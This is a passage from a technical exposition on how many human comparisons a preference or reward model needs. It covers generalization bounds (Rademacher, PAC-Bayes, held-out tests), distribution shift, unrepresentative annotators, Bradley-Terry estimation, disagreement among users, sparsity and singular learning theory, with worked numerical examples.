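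The proof reuses the example of the person whose preferences are coin tosses, now with 2n equally likely cases. At least half of these are missing from the sample, and any method can only guess at them. Its expected error, averaged over the tosses, is therefore at least 1/4, so for at least one outcome of the tosses, the error averaged over samples is at least 1/4. If q is the probability that the error is at least 1/8 for that outcome, the average is at most q + (1 − q)/8. For this to be at least 1/4, q must be at least 1/7.

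For a developer with 100,000 comparisons, 200,000 possible requests are enough for the theorem to apply, and there are more two-word requests than that. It does not contradict the union bound. If H is small, no rule in it fits a person like this, so the method comes close to the best rule in H and the best rule in H is useless. (A separate no-free-lunch result concerns inferring preferences from behaviour.)

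### Networks that can fit anything

VC dimension allows for the worst possible sample. *Rademacher complexity* uses the actual one. Toss a coin for each record, write σᵢ = 1 for heads and −1 for tails, and see how closely the losses of some rule in H can follow the tosses:

R̂ = E[max over h in H of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ ℓ(h, xᵢ, yᵢ)]

Let L(h) be the error rate of a rule h on the distribution that generates the data, and L̂(h) its error rate on a sample of n independent draws from that distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in a class H satisfies L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + 2R̂ + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). The term R̂ measures how closely the errors of rules in H can match random coin flips. Each example gets a sign by a fair coin flip, +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Each rule is scored by adding the signs of the examples it gets wrong and dividing by n, and R̂ is the highest score in H, averaged over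 all possible flips. If H contains a single rule, R̂ is zero because the signs average to zero. If H can produce every pattern of errors on the sample, some rule always errs on exactly the examples that came up heads, so R̂ is 1/2 and the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible error rate.

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues reported that neural networks in practical use are in this position, since training can make them fit random labels perfectly. The same networks predict new cases well when trained on real labels. A bound that depends only on H and the inputs must allow the same gap between training error and error on new cases for both kinds of label. The gap is very large for random labels, so the bound cannot explain success on real ones. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) describes how the 2017 result renewed interest in why such networks generalize.

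Theorists then tried bounds that depend on the weights training produces, for instance on how far those weights moved from their starting values. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested two of these bounds on five-layer networks that recognize handwritten digits. As the number of training images m increased, the test error fell as 1/m^0.43, but the bounds rose as m^0.68. Ten times as many images cut the test error by 63% but made the bounds almost five times as large. The bounds scaled better with m when each training step used more images.

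All these bounds rely on *uniform convergence*, which means they limit the gap for every rule in some set simultaneously. Nagarajan and Kolter also proved that in some cases, one of them a simple linear classifier, no refinement of this approach can succeed. Even when they cut the set down to the rules that training returns, each with an expected error of at most some small ε, the best possible bound was still at least 1 − ε. A bound that large requires that, fairly often, some rule in the set gets nearly every record in a sample wrong, although it is right almost everywhere else. The rules are simple overall but have tiny irregularities. The proof does not settle whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit penalties on large weights.

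### Bounds for language models in 2025 and 2026

*PAC-Bayes* bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), the approach that has produced usable numbers, build on the weighted union bound. They apply to a distribution Q over rules, which the method may choose after seeing the data. KL(Q ‖ P) replaces ln(1/P(h)), and the two are equal if Q puts all its probability on a single rule h. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) traces the progress from Dziugaite and Roy's first non-vacuous bound for a neural network in 2017 to a guaranteed error rate of at most 40.9% for an image classifier on the ImageNet benchmark in 2022.

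For language models, Finzi and colleagues bound the loss in predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. In their typical case, the model has one weight for every 20 tokens of training text, and three bits are enough to store each weight. The training loss is about 2 nats, equivalent to choosing among seven equally likely tokens. The bound adds at most 1.8 nats, for a total of about 3.8 nats, or 45 equally likely tokens. Guessing at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 11 nats.

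*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) obtained much shorter descriptions by recording the course of training instead of the final weights. A "student" model generates candidate texts, and a "teacher" model selects which ones the student trains on. The description lists only the selections, which take few bits wherever the two models agree. It takes about one bit per weight, which would reduce the 1.8 nats in the typical case to about 0.7. The number of bits per weight falls as models grow, so the guarantee improves with scale. But the guarantee covers only text prediction by students trained this way.

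Human judgements are far scarcer than text, but the bound can still be useful because a pretrained model adds no bits to the description if the developer fixed it before drawing the sample. The description then has to cover only what training on the judgements changed. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, applied this to five language models that label an assistant's answers as safe or unsafe. LoRA, the standard way to adapt such a model with little compute, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Lamb and his co-authors also tried a version so restricted that the whole adaptation can fit into 80 bits.

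| Adaptation | Labelled examples | Error on test data | Guaranteed error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 792 | 0.14–0.20 | 0.36–0.40 |
| Restricted | 1,344 | 0.13–0.20 | 0.26–0.31 |
| Restricted | 28,984 | 0.14–0.28 | 0.18–0.32 |
| Restricted | 300,567 | 0.16–0.21 | 0.17–0.23 |
| Standard LoRA | 300,567 | 0.14–0.15 | 1.00 |

The simple formula explains most of this. With 792 examples, 80 bits allow a gap of 0.19. Standard LoRA needs at least 800,000 bits, which allow a gap of 0.96 even with 300,567 examples, before adding the sample error. Although standard LoRA has no guarantee, it is more accurate by 2 to 7 percentage points on the largest dataset.

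*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) reports a similar result for a model with four billion weights, trained on problems with checkable answers in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The model's guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of its measured accuracy. Standard LoRA again gave vacuous bounds. Each of the four datasets held more than 430,000 problems, several times the number of comparisons in a typical preference dataset.

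A developer can also keep the weights fixed and search for a prompt that makes a language model judge as people do. Prompts form a finite class, but *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that it is still too large for small samples. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 1,000 comparisons, the bound for 100-token prompts allows a gap of up to 0.74 between error on the sample and true error. A prior that favours ordinary English, at about 2 nats per token, lowers the bound to 0.32.

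A simpler way to get a guarantee for a network of any size is to test it on data not used in training. The network then counts as one rule fixed in advance. If a developer sets aside 10,000 of 100,000 comparisons, the gap is 0.012, rising to 0.022 if the same 10,000 are used to choose the best of 1,000 reward models. Lamb and colleagues found that such a test gave the better guarantee once they set aside about 10% of the data on their two smaller benchmarks, or 1% on the next largest. A developer with enough test data therefore has little reason to worry about the number of weights, and more reason to check the conditions of the bound, which a held-out test also relies on.

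### The same distribution at use as in training

Let p(x) be the probability of case x in the data and q(x) its probability in use. Suppose people judge each case the same way in both settings, and that no case is more than B times as likely in use as in the data, so that q(x) ≤ B · p(x) for every x. With ℓ(h, x) for the average loss on case x,

L_q(h) = Σₓ q(x) ℓ(h, x) ≤ B · Σₓ p(x) ℓ(h, x) = B · L_p(h)

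The error can grow by a factor of B, and does if all the mistakes fall where the ratio is highest. Suppose 1% of the comparisons concern medical questions, and a health service adopts the assistant, so that 30% of requests are now medical. B is then 30. A reward model with an error of 1% on the original data may have an error of 30% there, because it may have been wrong about every medical question and right about everything else. With an error of 10% on the original data, the bound is 300%, which is vacuous. If the data contain no medical questions, B is infinite, and no number of further comparisons of the same kind will help.

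New judgements from the new setting do help. As Zhu and colleagues note, a model chosen without reference to those judgements counts as a single fixed rule, so 1,000 new judgements give a gap of 0.039. But the developer may need to collect them often. According to Lamb and colleagues, a new model, a new system prompt, a different way of sampling answers and a change in what users ask each require a fresh calculation. Training a policy on the reward model also requires one. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a PAC-Bayes bound for that case. The bound has a separate term for the shift, which is the reward model's training error times a factor that depends on the policy. Drawing more prompts does not shrink this term.

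In *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, Spelda and Stritecky observe that the belief that next year's requests will resemble this year's is itself an induction, made by people and not by the model. Learning theory cannot justify this belief without the circularity Hume described, because the theory assumes a fixed distribution from the start. They conclude that a method can be justified only as the best available on its record so far. Online bounds are claims of this kind.

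### Independent and representative judges

Hoeffding's proof requires independent records at the step where it multiplies the averages. If 1,000 annotators each make 100 comparisons, the 100,000 records are not independent, since an annotator who likes bullet points will like them in every comparison. The inequality still applies if each annotator's average loss is treated as a single draw. That gives n = 1,000 and a gap of 0.039, ten times the gap for 100,000 independent records. The appropriate gap usually lies between these two values, depending on how much the annotators differ. Finzi and colleagues note that, for the same reason, ordinary bounds for text must count whole documents, not tokens.

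Dependent observations carry less information than the same number of independent ones, but an unrepresentative sample gives the wrong answer however large it is. Suppose 50% of an assistant's users prefer short answers, but 60% of annotators do. A million independent judgements from annotators will give an estimate within about a tenth of a percentage point of 60%. That estimate is off by ten points, about the error one would expect from asking 25 users chosen at random.

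In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) object to empirical alignment in general because of errors like this one. They take their list of errors from survey research. The pool of annotators may differ from the population of interest, some people decline to take part or skip sensitive questions, and those who answer tend to agree with whatever statement they are given or to choose the first or last option. The recorded variables may also miss what matters about a person. A larger sample reduces random sampling error but none of these other errors. They also cite a finding by Kirk and colleagues that the preferences people reveal in conversation with language models differ from those they had stated in a survey, so it is unclear which behaviour to observe. They recommend instead aligning systems with explicit axioms and making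 corrections after deployment. They favour axioms because they think people are better at stating rational principles than at following them.

Survey researchers partly correct for an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to under-represented groups. This works for traits the developer has recorded, such as age or country, but not for unrecorded ones. Anyone can read and dispute explicit principles, but the committee that writes them is a smaller and more self-selected sample than a pool of annotators.

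Learning from preferences can succeed even where theory guarantees nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a valid bound can be numerically loose, and the judges adapted with standard LoRA are an example. Their bound guarantees only that the error is at most 100%, while the measured error is 14%. A vacuous bound therefore doesn't show that learning has failed. But this does not answer Rodemann and colleagues, because the 14% comes from test data with the same origin as the training data. On such data, a reward model that had perfectly learned the tastes of an unrepresentative pool would score even better.

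### A truth outside the class

The bounds also hold under misspecification, but they don't lower L\*. If 60% of annotators prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, and the reward model's input doesn't identify the annotator, the model's error on this question will never fall below 40%, even with unlimited data.

Unlike a biased sample, this problem is visible in the data, because the sample error stays high. But an error of 40% could come either from two groups with firm and opposite tastes or from people who all slightly prefer short answers and choose inconsistently. The assistant should find out which group it is talking to in the first case, and give everyone short answers in the second. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by asking the same people the same question twice, but not by collecting more comparisons from new annotators.

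Noise in the labels also changes what the bounded error rate means. If annotators pick the worse answer at random 10% of the time, a reward model that is wrong about a fraction e of the pairs will disagree with them on a fraction 0.1 + 0.8e. A measured error of 14% then means that the model is wrong about 5% of the pairs. This correction works only if the mistakes are random. When annotators share a mistake, such as preferring a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, a reward model that copies them has a measured error of zero.

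### What an average leaves out

Even if every other condition holds, the bound limits only the average loss over cases. If an assistant's error rate is 1% and it answers ten million requests a day, it gives 100,000 wrong answers a day. These may be minor slips scattered over all topics, or they may include every answer about drug doses, if such questions make up less than 1% of requests. L(h) is the same in both cases. One could assign a higher loss to serious mistakes, but someone must decide in advance which mistakes are serious, and estimating a large but rare loss takes many records.

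The calculation used to eliminate Mara's wrong rules is also useful for rare failures. If a system fails with probability at least p on each trial, the probability that it completes n independent trials without failing is at most (1 − p)ⁿ. This bound drops below 5% once n reaches about 3/p, because ln 20 ≈ 3.

| Failure rate to rule out at 95% confidence | Flawless trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
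| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

One failure during testing raises the number of trials needed from 3/p to about 4.7/p. The rule still needs far fewer trials than Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the much larger random variation of error rates near one half and so would need 1.5 million trials to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

The rule applies to each topic separately. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% on all 1,000 topics at once, a developer needs about 990 flawless trials per topic, or nearly a million in total. Ordinary human comparisons cannot serve as these trials, because if annotators choose the worse answer one time in ten, a perfect reward model will appear to fail after about ten comparisons. The developer needs cases on which careful judges have already agreed, and each case requires several ordinary judgements.

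## Estimating a reward function from a limited number of comparisons

The bounds so far limit how often a rule wrongly predicts a choice. But a developer trains a policy on the rewards themselves, and has to estimate them from records that show only which option someone preferred. The usual method is *maximum likelihood*, which picks the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry model.

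### One pair of options

Suppose people compare two answers n times and choose the first one w times. If Δ is the margin of the first answer over the second, the logarithm of the probability of this record is

w ln σ(Δ) + (n − w) ln σ(−Δ)

The slope of this expression is w − nσ(Δ), so the expression peaks where σ(Δ) = w/n. The estimated margin is therefore ln(w/(n − w)), where the model's predicted probability of a win equals the observed share of wins. If the first answer wins 73 comparisons out of 100, the estimate is 0.99.

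Now suppose the true margin is 0.1. The better answer wins 52.5% of the time, and the estimate ranks the two answers wrongly if the better one wins less than half of the comparisons. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is at most e^(−2n · 0.025²), which falls to 5% at about 2,400 labels. This bound is loose, and about 1,100 labels are enough. Either number is large for a single pair, since a whole dataset holds around a hundred thousand comparisons. Near zero, σ(Δ) is about ½ + Δ/4, so the number of labels needed grows as 1/Δ², and a margin of 0.01 requires about 240,000 by Hoeffding's inequality. An isolated error at a margin of 0.1 does little harm, because a user who gets the worse answer loses only 0.1 in reward.

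When one answer nearly always wins, a few labels are enough to settle the order but give little information about the size of the margin. The estimate is more precise when the expression above curves more sharply at its peak. The curvature there is nσ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), and the standard error (the typical size of the estimation error) is one divided by its square root.

| True margin | Better answer wins | Labels to order the pair (95%) | Standard error of the margin with 1,000 labels |
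|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 2,400 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 29 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 8 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 7 | 0.39 |

At a margin of 5, the better answer has a 51% chance of winning all of the first 100 comparisons, and at a margin of 7 it has a 91% chance. If it does win them all, the formula estimates an infinite margin. Developers avoid this by capping the rewards or penalizing large ones, but then the cap or penalty, rather than the labels, determines the size of the large margins. The difference between 5 and 7 hardly affects what people choose, yet a policy trained on the rewards gains as much reward from it as from the difference between 0 and 2.

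### How comparisons connect

Nobody compares every answer with every other, so most margins are estimated from chains of comparisons. If people have compared A with B and B with C, the two estimated margins add up to a margin of A over C, and the variances of their errors also add.

Suppose 1,000 labels are available for comparing eleven answers of nearly equal quality. If the answers are arranged in a row and people compare only neighbours, each of the ten neighbouring pairs gets 100 labels. The standard error of the estimated reward difference is then 0.2 between neighbours but 0.63 between the two ends of the row. If people instead divide the 1,000 labels equally among all 55 pairs, the standard error is 0.2 for every pair. Comparing only neighbours would take 10,000 labels to reach that precision for the two ends.

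*Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) proves an error bound for any such pattern of comparisons. One term depends on the *effective resistance* between the two answers, which is the electrical resistance between them if every comparison were a wire. Long chains of comparisons increase it and parallel routes reduce it. The other term depends on the spectral gap, a measure of how hard it is to split the network in two. The error can be small even if the developer compares only a small fraction of the possible pairs. If the developer picks pairs at random from 10,000 answers, the network becomes connected at about 46,000 of the 50 million possible pairs. If the developer collects more than that by a logarithmic factor, the error for every pair still tends to zero as the network grows.

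If no comparison links two groups of answers, the data do not determine how rewards in one group compare with rewards in the other, because adding 100 to every reward in one group leaves the probability of every recorded comparison unchanged. Assistants' training data are always split like this, since people compare only answers to the same request. The split does no harm in itself, because the policy never has to choose between answers to different requests. But a reward model also scores answers that no one has compared, so a measure of how well the comparisons connect those answers must take the model's hypothesis class into account.

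Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, define one. For two reward functions f and g in H, they compare how much the functions disagree on the recorded pairs with how much they disagree on the responses the developer wants to score. The *connectivity* is the smallest ratio that any f and g give:

λ = min over f, g in H of E[(Δf − Δg)²] / Var(f − g)

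Here Δf is the margin that f gives to a recorded pair, and the variance is over responses to the same request in the intended use. Suppose the app has offered Mara only pairs of journeys that take equally long. Then the price rule and the trade-off rule, both in units of £10, give the same margin as each other on every recorded pair, so λ is zero, although their margins differ when the journeys take different amounts of time. If H gives every answer its own separate reward, λ reduces to the spectral gap.

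### Margin, connectivity and accuracy

A reward model orders a pair correctly whenever its error in the margin is smaller than the margin itself. It can therefore fail only on pairs with a true margin below some number k, or on pairs where its error is at least k. The share of pairs with an error that large is at most the mean squared error divided by k². So for every k,

accuracy ≥ (share of pairs with a true margin of at least k) − (mean squared error) / k²

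Suppose 90% of pairs have a margin of at least 0.5, and the mean squared error is 0.02. The model then orders at least 90% − 8% = 82% of pairs correctly. Pukdee and colleagues show that the mean squared error is at most a constant times 1/λ times the sum of the Rademacher complexity of H and a term that shrinks as 1/√n. If both terms shrink at that rate, cutting the bound to a quarter takes sixteen times as many comparisons. The constant also reflects the trouble with lopsided pairs, because it contains the factor 1/(σ(2B)(1 − σ(2B))), where B is the largest reward the class allows. This factor is 9.5 if rewards lie between −1 and 1, and about 22,000 if they lie between −5 and 5.

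They tested the two quantities on artificial data, in which sixteen random items served as both requests and responses and a small neural network determined the true rewards. In one experiment, they kept the order of the responses but spaced the rewards evenly, so that no margin was very small. A network of the same design then learned the order from fewer comparisons, and most of the improvement was on the pairs whose margins had been smallest. The advantage faded as the number of comparisons grew.

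In another experiment, they kept the rewards and changed which responses appeared as the rejected ones. Drawing almost only very bad responses, or almost only very good ones, gave low connectivity. Accuracy was always poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high. This fits the definition of λ as a worst case, since the two functions hardest to tell apart may be unrelated to the true one. Choosing the rejected responses to maximize λ improved accuracy when margins were large but not when they were small.

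The last experiment used real data. The researchers took 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and trained a linear layer on top of an otherwise unchanged language model with eight billion weights. They tested all four reward models on requests from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
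| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

With equal numbers of pairs, accuracy differed by eight percentage points across the four datasets. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF have the lowest connectivity to the test, since they contain many comparisons about safety and the test requests are general. SHP has the highest connectivity but the smallest margins, and comes second. The pattern agrees with the theory, except that PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and did no worse. But there are only four datasets, and the winner had an advantage because the test used the same kind of requests as its own. The margins are also estimates from the fitted models. A true margin of 10 would mean that people choose the worse answer once in 22,000 comparisons, and no pool of annotators is that consistent. Another reward model,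 rather than people, supplied the correct answers for the test.

A developer can calculate connectivity before paying for labels if they have a sample of the requests and responses that the reward model will have to score. But the true margins depend on people's preferences, so the developer can learn them only by estimating the rewards.

### When people do not choose as the model assumes

So far the choices have followed the Bradley–Terry model for some set of rewards. This is a strong condition, because it requires odds to multiply along a chain. If Mara takes train A over B with odds of 2.7 to 1 (73%), and B over C with the same odds, the model requires her to take A over C with odds of 7.4 to 1 (88%).

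Suppose a person chooses A over B 80% of the time, B over C 80% of the time and C over A 80% of the time, perhaps because each pair draws her attention to a different feature. No Bradley–Terry rewards can reproduce these probabilities. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the expected loss in such a case equals a constant plus the average KL divergence of the true choice probabilities from the model's, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. As the amount of data grows, maximum likelihood therefore converges to the Bradley–Terry model that minimizes this weighted average.

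If Mara sees the three pairs equally often, the best-fitting model gives all three trains the same reward. It predicts 50% for every pair and is wrong by 30 percentage points on each. If the app offers A and B ten times as often as the other pairs, the model ranks A first, C second and B last. It then predicts that she will take A over C 64% of the time, but she does so only 20% of the time. If the app instead offers B and C ten times as often, B comes first. Collecting more records in the same proportions only makes each of these conflicting estimates more precise.

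One can remove the dependence on how often each pair appears. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) scores language models by estimating the log-odds for every pair, then finding the rewards whose differences are closest to those log-odds in squared distance, with all pairs weighted equally. This method gives Mara's three trains equal rewards whichever pairs the app favours. However, the developer must estimate a choice probability for every pair, and the rewards still do not represent the circle.

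Pukdee and colleagues used simulations to study how the two kinds of error change as data grow. They simulated choices that followed a Bradley–Terry model, and choices that violated it but for which it was still the nearest such model. They measured how far the estimated rewards were from that model's rewards, and how far the predicted choice probabilities were from the true ones.

| Comparisons | Error in rewards, model true | Error in rewards, model false | Error in choice probabilities, model true | Error in choice probabilities, model false |
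|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 2,048 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 0.054 | 0.092 |
| 32,768 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 0.029 | 0.072 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

The estimated rewards approach their target whether the model is true or false, but the error in the predicted choice probabilities ends up more than twice as large when the model is false. That error was still falling slowly at the last row, but more comparisons would not remove most of it. When the model is true, an error of 0.098 in the rewards goes with an error of 0.028 in the probabilities. The reward error of 0.073 under the false model should therefore account for only about 0.02 of the remaining 0.066 error in the probabilities, and the rest comes from the mismatch. A developer who checks only whether the estimated rewards have stopped changing would see no problem in either case.

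When H is misspecified, for example because it lacks a feature, the general version of the theorem divides part of the resulting error by λ, as it does the sampling error. A reward function that is slightly wrong on the recorded pairs can therefore be badly wrong on the responses it scores later.

There is one way to make the model true by construction. If the chosen response and the rejected one come independently from two sources, for instance a good writer and a bad one, the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, with the reward

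r(y) = ln(p₊(y) / p₋(y))

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the good and the bad source produce y. This reward measures which writer a response resembles, though, so the fit can be perfect and still tell the developer nothing about what people prefer. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may be false for pairs in which someone made one response by editing the other, because the two are then not independent. In the *RightDiff* pairs of a program and its buggy copy, the correct version always wins, so no finite margin fits.

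### When people disagree with one another

Even if each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, the pooled choices of a group generally do not. Suppose an assistant can answer plainly or add a joke. The joke raises the reward by 1 for 70% of users and lowers it by 10 for the other 30%, so on average it lowers the reward by 2.3. Yet the answer with the joke wins a comparison with probability 0.7 · σ(1) + 0.3 · σ(−10), or 51.2%, and a single Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled comparisons gives it a reward 0.05 higher than the plain answer. The result would be practically the same if the 30% disliked the joke a thousand times as much.

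*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a more general version of this example. A single choice shows which option a person prefers but not how strongly, and someone who rejects the joke every time cannot reject it more often. The paper shows that if the differences between the compared responses follow a normal distribution, the pooled fit is proportional to a weighted average of people's rewards. Each person's weight is the average of σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), the variance of that person's choice when the reward margin is Δ. This variance is 0.20 at a margin of 1 and 0.00005 at a margin of 10, so the people with the firmest preferences get very little weight.

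It is debatable whether annotators whose choices imply stronger preferences should count for more. The scale of Bradley–Terry rewards reflects the noise in the choices, so a careful annotator with mild tastes looks the same as a careless one with strong tastes. Averaging the rewards would therefore give a careful annotator more influence than a careless one with the same tastes. Fitting a single reward function to the pooled comparisons is closer to counting votes. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof that it ranks options by the Borda count, which scores each option by how often it beats the others. They prefer average reward because it is the standard measure of welfare in economics, but that measure requires a common scale for different people, which comparisons alone do not provide.

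A developer may want the average reward, but in general no method can recover it from pooled comparisons, since the 51.2% for the joke could also come from users who all like it by a margin of 0.05. The *sign estimator* avoids this problem by assuming that people's rewards are spread symmetrically around their average, so that the majority always prefers the option in each pair with the higher average reward. The developer looks for the reward function that agrees with the most recorded choices, regardless of the size of the margins, instead of maximizing the likelihood. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, the direction of the estimated weights converges to that of the average weights, with an error that shrinks as n^(−1/3), where n is the number of comparisons. Halving the error takes eight times as many comparisons, rather than the four times needed at the more usual rate of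 n^(−1/2).

The researchers tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people. Each was a language model given a summary of a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions, and it judged 43,834 pairs of answers from an assistant. With 200,000 comparisons, the standard fit was 63° away from the true average direction and the sign estimator was 41° away, where 90° would mean no relation. The sign estimator disagreed with the average reward on fewer than 8% of pairs, compared with about 13% for the standard fit. The simulated people did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the improvement does not depend entirely on it. But the sign estimator fails on the joke, where the assumption is badly wrong. It also ranks the joke first, because 51.2% of people prefer it.

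Another remedy is to ask people to rank three or more responses instead of choosing between two. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* proves that if each person judges only finitely many pairs, their choices cannot identify the different preferences in a population, even with infinitely many people, whereas such rankings can. If half the users always rank three answers A, B, C and the other half always rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, as it would if everyone were indifferent and chose at random. Rankings distinguish the two cases, because the divided population produces only two of the six possible orders. They also show that B is nobody's favourite, though a developer might prefer it as a compromise.

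*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) is a popular method that trains the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. It uses β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) as the reward of response y and adjusts the policy π until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. Disagreement among users is a problem for DPO too. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali et al., 2025) proves that full feedback from every type of user makes it possible to learn the optimal policy in the limit, but no loss function that trains the policy directly both achieves this and is sample-efficient. A developer with a limited budget may therefore have to choose between a method that converges to the optimal policy and one that gets closer to it with the data the developer can afford.

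People also care about many different things, and Im and Li (2025), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, ask how many examples each of them takes. They assume K values, such as caution about risk or open-mindedness. In the language model's internal representation, each value has its own direction, at right angles to the others, with one cluster of statements that express the value and one of statements that oppose it. With Q examples from each cluster, and after a limited amount of training, the error on new statements is at most

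2KQ²e^(−Q/45)

Keeping this below 5% requires a Q of about 880 for ten values, 995 for a hundred and 1,110 for a thousand. Each tenfold increase in the number of values adds only about 115 examples per cluster, so Q grows with the logarithm of K. The total, 2KQ, rises from 17,600 to 2.2 million.

These figures are optimistic, because the theorem holds only with a certain probability. For ten values, the stated lower limit on this probability is negative until Q reaches at least about 160,000, so the theorem guarantees nothing at 880 examples. To keep the probability fixed, Q would also have to grow somewhat faster than the logarithm of K. The proof covers only one-token answers and training of the last layer, but Im and Li found the expected pattern when they trained whole models on one to sixteen personality traits. In three models, the test error rose almost in a straight line with the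 number of traits. These results don't cover people who disagree about the same answer, since each value has its own statements and everyone agrees which of them express it.

### Fewer features and different questions

There are two replies to these difficulties, one about the number of comparisons and one about the people who make them. The first is that preferences may be simpler than the model that represents them. Mara's choices may depend on price, time and the number of changes, not on the hundreds of other things an app could record about a train.

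Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, analyze a reward that is a weighted sum of d features and calculate how much it helps if only k of them matter. With n comparisons, the lowest achievable squared error in the margins is proportional to d/n if all the features may matter, and to k ln(d/k)/n if only k do. There are roughly (d/k)^k ways to pick k features out of d, and the error depends on the logarithm of that number, as in the union bound. If only 100 of 2,048 features matter, the same precision takes about a seventh as many comparisons as when all of them may matter, ignoring constant factors.

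Trying every set of 100 features would take too much computation. The practical method adds a penalty to the loss, proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which sets most weights to exactly zero. This method comes close to the best possible rate if the features are not too strongly correlated. The penalty raised accuracy by at least 3% when the researchers trained only the last layer of a language model with a billion weights, and by 0.9% when they trained the whole model.

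People's preferences may not be this sparse. The fit kept 4.5% of the features with 800 comparisons and 7.5% with 3,200, so it may have been keeping as many as the data could support. The theory also measures error on the recorded pairs, so it does not solve the problem of connectivity. Sparsity does not help with a false choice model or with disagreement, because it reduces only the error that more comparisons would also reduce.

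The other reply is to change how people answer, so that their choices fit the model better. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with a game in which a vehicle crosses a grid. The vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Subjects learned these rules and then compared short stretches of driving. The usual model assumes they prefer the stretch that earns more points. A rival model assumes they prefer the one with less *regret*, meaning the one in which the driver made better decisions. The two models make different predictions if, for instance, one vehicle picks up a coin while driving away from its destination and the other heads straight for its destination.

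| What the researchers changed | Subjects per group | Choices closer to the points model | Choices closer to the regret model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the points or the regret of each stretch | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught subjects to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught them in one game, tested them in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No significant change |

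The researchers reworded the question "Which path do you prefer?" to ask about immediate outcomes or about good decisions. In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question meant to steer subjects towards a third model moved them significantly towards the regret model instead. Fatigue may explain the failed transfer to a new game, since calculating regret is laborious. Untrained subjects were closer to the regret model than trained subjects were to the points model, so a developer might do better to change the model than to train people to fit it.

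When subjects' choices followed the model more closely, the rewards learned from them were usually better, but not always. Subjects trained to count points followed the points model more closely than untrained subjects, but the rewards learned from their choices produced worse driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to identifiability, since even choices that follow the model may not single out the right reward function.

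The researchers told their subjects what the rewards were, so they could check whether a new question changed only how people expressed a preference. An assistant's developer can't make this check. If the developer asks annotators which answer is more accurate instead of which they prefer, the choices may become more consistent because the annotators are judging something else.

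## What the prior decides when the data do not

Three rules fitted Mara's first three records, so an app that had to book her next train could choose among them only by its prior. More records will correct a bad prior if the competing hypotheses disagree about those records. For a Bayesian learner comparing two hypotheses,

ln(odds after n records) = ln(prior odds) + Σᵢ ln(P₁(yᵢ | xᵢ) / P₂(yᵢ | xᵢ))

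Suppose the first hypothesis correctly predicts that Mara takes the direct train 73% of the time, while the second predicts 50%. Each record then adds 0.11 to the sum on average, so a learner who starts with odds of a million to one against the first hypothesis reaches even odds after about 126 records. But if both hypotheses give the same probability to everything Mara might do, every term in the sum is zero, and the odds remain the prior odds however many records the learner sees.

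### A simpler model that wins for a while

In a neural network each hypothesis is a setting of the weights, and many neighbouring settings behave almost identically, so it makes sense to compare whole regions of settings. Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* does this. Let ℓₙ(w) be the average loss on n records with weights w, where the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the recorded choice, and let φ be the prior. The posterior probability of a region U is proportional to

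Z(U) = ∫ e^(−nℓₙ(w)) φ(w) dw, taken over U

For large n, if u is the best setting in the region,

−ln Z(U) ≈ n · ℓₙ(u) + λ(u) · ln n

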